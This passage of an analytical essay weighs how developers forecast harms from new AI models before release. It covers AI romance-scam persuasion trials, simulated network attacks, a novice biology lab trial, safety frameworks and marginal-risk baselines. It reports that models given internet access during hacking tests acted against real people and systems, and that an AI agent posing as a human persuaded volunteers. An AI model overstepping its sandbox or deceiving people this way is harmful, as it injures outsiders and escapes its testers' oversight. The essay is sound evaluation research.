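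The researchers then had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two strangers for a week. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They trusted the AI agent more and sent it 70–80% of their messages. On the last day, the AI agent and the human stranger each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

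The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and may be desperate. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the AI agent recommended a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity tool itself. The volunteers had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. Most people would also be much more willing to install a free app than to send their savings to someone they had never met.

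Despite these problems, the trial covers winning trust, the stage that Steel's method would choose to test. The record of earlier frauds could then provide evidence about the last stage, unless the new model can handle that stage too, or people are less willing to pay an AI agent they trust than a human swindler they trust.

None of these trials was a pre-release test. The researchers used models that were already on sale and are now one or more generations old, so applying the results to a new model on release day requires extrapolation, as it does with the harm record. But a developer could repeat the trials with an unreleased model. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, which is enough time for a week of conversations.

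### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking tests don't need volunteers, so testers can run them on a new model quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test on the model that Epoch AI placed about seven months ahead of the trend. In the first, the model had to break into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

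These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many computers. For the second kind of test, the AI Security Institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Attacking it takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. How much that difference matters depends on the attacker's aim, since a thief might find something worth stealing halfway through.

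The network had no security staff and lacked many common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also given it access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI wrote that, for these reasons, it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

A developer may also keep improving a model after the testers have finished, so even a test of the new model can be of a slightly different version. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance. But the newer version also finished a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it.

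Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, on all 12 attempts, at best in 5 hours and 18 minutes and for about $50 of computing. If the model's true success rate were below 78%, 12 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so this result is much firmer than 3 out of 10. But a mistake in the setup had given the model a head start, and there was still no security team watching. The safeguards were also off, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the model.

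AISI published these results on December 1, two weeks after OpenAI released the model, so people outside the companies and agencies involved did not have the best evidence about its hacking ability on release day. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on computer security, responded by urging them to reassess their resilience now.

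Making the tests more realistic can be dangerous. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had given models internet access during some tests because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the models used it to act against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. By October 1 it could resume most of its work. The new limits make the tests safer but could also make them less like a real attack.

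Accidents of this kind are clearer evidence than any simulation that models can get into real systems. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, as the journalist Alexander Martin recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In most cases, however, the models used basic means, such as exposed passwords, rather than the expert skills that the hardest tests measure.

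### Checking the hacking tests against later attacks

The Mythos Preview results date from April, so by the end of the year they could be partly compared with real attacks. On September 22, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws more often, though the head of the NCSC expected a sharp rise in incidents. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September.

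The last two reports seem to conflict, since the rise should already have been under way on November 3. They may describe different things, because attackers can use AI more without exploiting more flaws in total. The NCSC may also have taken several weeks to recognize the pattern. A developer who decided in early November that the hacking tests had been too alarming would have had reason to reconsider before the end of the month.

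The rise is consistent with the tests, which suggest that models can now do much of an attacker's work, but it doesn't show that any tested model caused harm. The NCSC attributed it largely to hacking software that attackers combined with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers, which may have been to leading models or to much weaker ones. The NCSC also said that attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness. Counting such attacks would be a poor way to test whether Mythos Preview's success on a 32-step network had been a useful warning.

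### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic published test for biology, a randomized trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

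The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers often use in the laboratory. The main outcome was the number of people who completed the three central tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), and the difference was not significant.

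The models may still have helped. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and the largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without them. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

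The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the actual rates, they would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without a model and 27% with one. They were clearly too optimistic about what novices could do in eight weeks, but it is less clear that they were wrong about how much the models help. Their predictions imply that models make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). Someone who expected the models to double the success rate could reasonably still think so after seeing the result.

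Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a video than from a chatbot. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without models became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

Computer-based tests of similar models had very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve with or without models, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

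The 4.16 is about correct answers and the 1.4 is about laboratory work finished by different people, so the two are not directly comparable. But the contrast shows how wrong a forecaster could be in treating a computer test score as the model's effect in a laboratory. On release day, a developer usually has only the computer test for its new model. An eight-week trial would not have fitted into SecureBio's 18 days, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, by which time the companies had newer models.

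The trial was also easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, and they practiced the tasks separately without joining them into one project. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Whether biology is tested as directly as fraud

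| Test | Outcome | People or systems tested | What remains untested | Could later records check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on fraud (Mai and colleagues) | How usable the answers are | 14 models | Whether criminals use the advice and victims pay | Hardly, because reports rarely name the model |
| Phishing emails (Heiding and colleagues) | Clicks on a link | 101 people, mostly at universities | Giving up a password or money | Partly, through complaints and bank records |
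| Romance scams (Gressel and colleagues) | Installing a harmless app | 22 people, mostly at a university | Sending money | Partly, but months later |
| Hacking (AI Security Institute) | Steps toward taking over a network | A simulated network without defenders | Getting in, avoiding defenders and profiting | Partly, through incident reports |
| Laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | Completing laboratory tasks | 153 novices | Obtaining materials, completing a whole project and causing harm | Very unlikely, unless there is an attack or a discovered attempt |

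Testing for biology, the usual example of a net-new harm, involves as much effort before release as testing for fraud, if not more. Someone who doubts the contrast between the two kinds of harm could therefore argue that biology is tested just as directly. The laboratory trial had a control group, a preregistered plan and graders who did not know which group a sample came from. It was larger than any of the fraud trials and lasted eight times as long as the romance study. OpenAI has formal thresholds for biology and none for fraud, and a harm like the novice's weapon is "measurable" in OpenAI's sense because such tests exist.

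Fraud tests, however, come closer to the harm than biology tests do. Once a volunteer has trusted a stranger enough to install an app, the main step left is payment, and many thousands of victims have described how that happens. A novice who has completed a set of laboratory tasks still has several difficult steps left, and nobody has recorded a novice completing those with a model's help.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this difference. Suppose a new model raises the share of targets who come to trust a swindler from 10% to 15%, and the share of novices who complete the laboratory work from 6% to 9%. Both are 50% increases. If nothing else changes, romance fraud and the risk of a weapon also rise by 50%, and a forecaster can work this out without knowing how likely the later steps are. But for fraud, the forecaster can multiply the increase by known losses. If those were $900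 million a year, the added harm would be $450 million a year. For the weapon, the forecaster knows only that a very uncertain risk has grown by 50%.

The assumption that nothing else changes is doubtful in both cases. The increase would be larger if the model also helped with later steps, and smaller if the people who succeeded only with its help were more likely to fail at the next step.

A test that finds no effect is more reassuring for biology than for fraud. If a model gives novices no useful help with any of the steps they find difficult, it adds very little to the risk of a biological weapon, however uncertain the other steps are. With fraud, a cheaper model can still increase the number of attempts.

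But a developer needs a clear negative result to use this argument, and those are becoming harder to get. The laboratory trial could not rule out that models from mid-2025 doubled the success rate. OpenAI already rates its newest models High for biology, so it relies on safeguards rather than a negative result.

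## What the remaining difference should change in a release decision

A fraud forecast usually has a firmer starting point than a forecast about a novice's weapon, although both require the developer to estimate the new model's effect. How much this difference should matter depends on the developer's decision rule. The developer could multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability and compare the results (an expected-loss rule), restrict a model only after someone has shown that the model does harm (a proof rule), or add safeguards whenever it cannot rule out serious harm (a precautionary rule).

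### Comparing expected losses

The expected-loss rule is close to what Roache recommended in her reply to Nordmann, and some proposals for company policy resemble it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a research memo from Oxford, proposes that developers sort AI systems into categories by expected harm and decide in advance which safeguards each category needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to explain in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

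Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses $20 billion a year to fraud, and forecasters expect a new model to raise that loss by between 0.1% and 2%. They also think releasing the model would add between one in a million and one in a thousand to the yearly probability of a catastrophe costing $500 billion.

| | Fraud | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | $20 billion every year | $500 billion if it happens |
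| What the model adds | 0.1% to 2% | A yearly probability of 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Added expected loss per year | $20 million to $400 million | $0.5 million to $500 million |
| Highest figure divided by lowest | 20 | 1,000 |

Both results are ranges based on assumptions, because nobody has measured the percentages or the probabilities. Which harm is larger depends on where the true values fall in each range. If both are at the low end, fraud is 40 times as large as the catastrophe. If both are at the high end, the catastrophe is slightly larger. If fraud is at the low end and the catastrophe is at the high end, the catastrophe is 25 times as large as fraud.

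Averaging each range does not settle which risk comes first, because the ranking depends on how the average is taken. The midpoints are $210 million for fraud and about $250 million for the catastrophe, which puts the catastrophe first. But a forecaster who is unsure even of the order of magnitude might think a probability between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 is as likely as one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude in this way gives averages of about $127 million for fraud and $72 million for the catastrophe, which puts fraud first. There is no data on past catastrophes to show which average is better.

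A release brings both risks, but the developer can add safeguards against each and rarely has to choose between them. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year, including the inconvenience to honest users, and prevents 90% of the added harm. It pays for itself if the added harm is more than about $33 million. For fraud, this means an increase of at least 0.17%. Most of the forecasters' range is above that threshold, so they can usually recommend the safeguard without agreeing on a number. For the catastrophe, it means an added probability of at least 1 in 15,000. That threshold is well inside the forecasters' range, so they may disagree about whether to pay for the safeguard.

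The better starting point for fraud makes the calculation more likely to settle what to do, though it doesn't make fraud the larger harm. Further research may therefore be worth more for the catastrophe. A study that narrowed the increase in fraud to between 0.5% and 1% would leave the recommendation unchanged, while one that put the added probability of a catastrophe below 1 in 100,000 could save the developer $30 million a year.

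Even with better data, the rule would have a weakness, because it treats a certain loss of $500 million a year as equal to a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $500 billion. Many people would pay extra to avoid the second, just as they pay more for home insurance than they expect to get back.

### Waiting for proof

No major developer seems to have adopted a pure proof rule, though Meta's safety framework may come closest. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) quote Meta as saying that a model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". They find it unclear how Meta applies this condition.

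Meta does not require a past attack, so a forecast could in principle be enough. But a model can make an attack much more likely without being necessary for it, and if an attacker could use either of two models equally well, neither is necessary. Williams and colleagues at GovAI describe a similar problem in law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two of them would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each company can argue that he would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, but courts in some places would hold all five liable.

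A strict proof rule would prevent any restriction on release day in the invented example, even on help with fraud. People who ask for proof usually mean something looser, such as evidence that harm of the same kind already happens. Under that looser rule, the developer would restrict help with fraud but not help with weapons, even if the added probability of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000. Only a disaster could then provide proof, because it would take centuries without one to show that the risk had not doubled.

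The rule does guard against a real problem, because safeguards get in the way of legitimate work and a developer who accepts any imaginable harm as grounds for a restriction can always justify another one. A more practical version would require proof of something the developer can test, such as whether the model gives novices substantial help. Even so, several developers added safeguards in 2025 without that proof.

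### The biological safeguards of 2025

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), three leading developers added stronger safeguards to new models that year because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help people create biological weapons.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, although it could not yet tell whether the model had reached the danger threshold in its policy. A model would reach that threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy required the protections for any model that had reached the threshold, and also for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it. The company had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections,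 but Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests.

Anthropic applied the protections anyway. They included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

In July, OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology and chemistry. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said that releasing it without the protections for that level would have been "deeply irresponsible", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI treated its next major model, GPT-5, as High for the same reason. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear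 Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's approach as an example to other developers.

Both companies followed a limited form of the precautionary rule. They released their models and used the rule to decide which safeguards to add. The safeguards were fairly easy to accommodate, and Anthropic expected its classifiers to need only a moderate amount of extra computing. As Nordmann might have pointed out, being unable to rule out a harm is a weak reason to give up a product, but it may be reason enough to add a filter that most users never notice.

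The companies also had specific reasons for caution. They could describe how a model might help a novice, the harm would be enormous, and Opus 4 had improved on relevant tests. If the precautionary rule didn't require reasons like these, it would apply to almost everything, because no test can rule out a harm completely. A developer also has to decide how sure it must be that the safeguards work. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's standard for High models "super vague" on this point.

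It is hard to say whether the rule led to the right decision in 2025, because the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle how much that year's models could help novices. In 2026, OpenAI reported that a specialized biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, had met its threshold for High, so it no longer had to rely on precaution for that model. Even if the protections were unnecessary for the first models that had them, developers had time to improve the protections before stronger models arrived. In August 2026, OpenAI applied similar reasoning to hacking when it responded to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical.

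Anthropic (2026) later reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic considered this uncertainty enough reason to add protections to its own models, at a cost it found reasonable, but a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act. It also warned that one company might be unable to provide the protections needed for more capable models alone.

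Developers have less need for a precautionary rule for fraud. They can be almost certain that some scammers will use a new model, and the expected losses are often large enough to justify ordinary safeguards.

### What to compare the new model with

Any estimate of what a model adds also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, contrasts two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of safety policies found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used.

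The invented figures below show how much this can matter:

| | Without modern AI | With existing models | With the new model too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud per year | $15 billion | $20 billion | $20.2 billion |
| Yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe | 10 in a million | 500 in a million | 550 in a million |

The added harm from fraud is $5.2 billion a year against the pre-AI baseline, 26 times the $200 million against the post-AI baseline. For the catastrophe, it is $270 million a year against the pre-AI baseline, about 11 times the $25 million against the post-AI baseline. These differences come from the choice of baseline, since everyone agrees on the numbers in the table.

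A developer deciding whether to release one model needs something close to the post-AI baseline, because other models will still be available if it withholds its own. A government that wants to limit the total risk from AI will find the pre-AI baseline more useful. Companies combine the two. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021, but it also considers what other companies have released when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

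Some companies go further and let a competitor's behavior affect their own safeguards. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in some way, according to Williams and colleagues at GovAI.

A clause in OpenAI's policy allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) said the policy meant OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause mentions only adjusting safeguards, but the result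 could be much the same.

The reasoning is that strong safeguards on one model do little good if criminals can use another. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds plausible but think it holds only if criminals know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. A terrorist might instead choose the most famous model, and a swindler might stay with a service he already pays for and has built his routine around. Weakening the safeguards on those models would then be a mistake.

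Companies would also struggle to confirm that a competitor's safeguards are weaker, because developers keep some safeguards secret. A competitor's capabilities are hard to judge too. Anthropic was not sure whether its own Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would presumably know less about someone else's model. Williams and colleagues also doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

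### Small steps and large totals

David Krueger, who wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* with Casper and Hadfield-Menell, objects to using marginal risk to decide what is acceptable. His concern resembles the "boiling frog" problem. He adds that a developer can make the added risk from each release look small by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed, and that several developers can do this at once. He compares a developer that excuses its own risk by pointing to others with a laboratory whose poor security might start a pandemic. The laboratory's conduct would still be unacceptable if another laboratory were just as careless.

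His objection is strongest against a fixed limit for each release. Suppose a developer refuses to release any model that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. A model that adds 1 in 1,000 would fail, but ten models that each add 1 in 10,000 would all pass, even though together they add the same risk.

The expected-loss rule is less vulnerable in principle. With a $500 billion catastrophe, each of the ten models adds an expected loss of $50 million, and together they add $500 million, the same as the single large step. A developer that weighs each model's expected loss against its benefits therefore counts the full amount. In practice, the increase from each small step may be too small for any test to detect, and if the developer records all ten increases as zero, its decisions leave out the $500 million.

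A developer can reduce this problem by keeping a running total from a fixed starting point. Anthropic has adopted something similar by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with other companies plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. But by Anthropic's own account, its previous policy committed it to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Under the new policy, Anthropic is more open about total risk but makes a weaker promise to limit it.

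### Whether a post-AI baseline helps with the harm record

A post-AI baseline makes past harm data more useful for estimating harm without the new model. Criminals were already using AI when recent figures were recorded, so those figures are fairly close to the table's column for existing models. With a pre-AI baseline, a forecaster has to estimate how much fraud there would be today if nobody had built modern AI, which nobody can observe.

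The record is less useful for estimating what the new model adds. Of the $5.2 billion in the pre-AI comparison, $5 billion has already been lost and has left some trace in complaints and bank records, though it is hard to separate from other fraud. None of the $200 million in the post-AI comparison has been lost yet. Even afterward, it would be difficult to detect by comparing annual totals, because a 2% error in a $20 billion total is $400 million.

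Even as an estimate of the level of harm, the record may be out of date because of the reporting lag. A baseline for Claude Fable 5.2 that included only the models reflected in the FBI's latest figures would leave out Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and would attribute some of their harm to Fable 5.2.

Tests are better suited to this comparison, because a developer can give the old and new models the same tasks. Williams and colleagues write that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, since catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar direct comparison for organizations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system but cannot tell how often either gives the right result. A developer that did something similar could learn that its new model helps novices more than the old one did, but it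 would still not know how dangerous the old one was.

### The Berkeley proposal for combining evidence

A developer therefore has records that help estimate the level of some crimes, tests that help estimate the difference between models, and little but judgment for much of the rest. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes combining all three in a Bayesian network. It criticizes companies' current thresholds for using vague words such as "meaningful", leaving baselines unclear, and treating a model as risky on one side of a line and safe on the other. It also argues that many thresholds focus too much on novel threats and may miss gradual changes in common attacks.

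A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows from each variable to those it influences. The analyst lists each variable's possible states and specifies how likely each state is for every combination of states of the variables that influence it. For phishing, Jackson and colleagues suggest variables such as how credible the messages are, who the attackers are, how often defenses detect them, and how quickly defenders adapt.

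A very small network shows how this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that email filters miss 10% of clumsy phishing emails and 20% of convincing ones, and that a new model raises the share of convincing emails from 40% to 60%. The share of all phishing emails that get past the filters is then:

before: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%

after: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%

A 50% rise in the share of convincing emails therefore increases the total number that get through by only about 14%, if attackers send as many as before. Analysts can also reason backward from the emails that get through. After the release, 12 in every 16 of them, or 75%, are convincing. In a larger network, software recalculates every connected estimate when someone adds new evidence.

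The numbers would come from model tests, exercises in which people try to misuse a model, records of past attacks, published research and expert opinion. Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of attacks of some type succeed, and the analyst counts this as 6 successes in 20 cases. If 10 of the next 100 real attacks succeed, the combined estimate is 16 in 120, or about 13%. If nobody observes any real attacks, the estimate stays at 30%.

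The same method would therefore rest on different evidence for different harms. Real cases of ordinary phishing could soon outweigh expert judgment, but most of the probabilities for a weapon made by a novice would still come from experts.

Cybersecurity is one of the more promising fields for this approach, because companies and researchers have invested heavily in collecting data on attacks. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that "little to no information exists" in some areas, including AI-enabled incidents. They also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for their products. A network that used those companies' figures could produce a precise answer that is exaggerated too.

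Checking a finished network would be difficult too, because there is no set of known cases in which AI risk became intolerable. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as asking experts whether anything important is missing, or giving the network data from before a known attack to see whether it would have predicted the attack. They point out that researchers have used such networks for ship collisions and chemical accidents, which are also rare. But ships and chemical plants probably change less from year to year than AI models do, so a network for AI would need revising more often.

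A developer could benefit from building a network even if it didn't trust the final probability. Its staff could change one input at a time to find which uncertain number affects the result most, then study that number before the release. But a network cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a question for society.

### What each view would have an assessor do

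Suppose a developer's safety committee has the forecasts from the first example: $20 million to $400 million a year in added fraud, and $0.5 million to $500 million a year in added expected loss from a catastrophe.

An assessor who thinks estimates of amplified harm have firmer evidence behind them would use the two forecasts differently. For fraud, they would compare the cost of each safeguard with the losses it is likely to prevent. For the catastrophe, they would put little trust in any single probability. They might follow the precautionary rule when safeguards are cheap and pay for more tests when they are expensive. It would be a mistake to give fraud more protection just because its estimates are better supported.

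An assessor who considers every harm a forecast on release day would ask the same questions about AI-amplified harms and the catastrophe: what the baseline is, how old the figures are, what assumption connects those figures to the new model, and what range is estimated for the added harm. They would reject a standard of proof that the committee applied only to the catastrophe. They could still conclude that one forecast was better than the other, but only after comparing the assumptions behind them.

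An assessor who wants to measure harm as access widens would first ask which harms the developer could detect and stop in time. For fraud, they might recommend opening the model to a small group, arranging for banks to report suspicious losses, and deciding beforehand how much fraud would halt the expansion. For the catastrophe, they would want strong safeguards in place before any outside user had access.

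All three assessors could support cheap safeguards like those of 2025, but they are more likely to disagree about expensive ones. Suppose the committee could delay the release by six months, at a cost of $250 million in lost benefits. The delay would prevent $10 million to $200 million in fraud and $0.25 million to $250 million in expected loss from a catastrophe. Preventing fraud cannot justify the delay by itself, so the decision depends on the catastrophe estimate, which is less certain.

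The first assessor might hesitate to give up $250 million because of an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. The second would point out that the fraud estimate is also a forecast, and that leaving the catastrophe out of the calculation is the same as giving it a probability of zero. The third would probably suggest a limited release, which would preserve some of the benefits and show how swindlers use the model. But six months of limited release without an attack would reveal almost nothing about the probability of a catastrophe, so the committee would still have to decide how much risk to accept before releasing the model to everyone.
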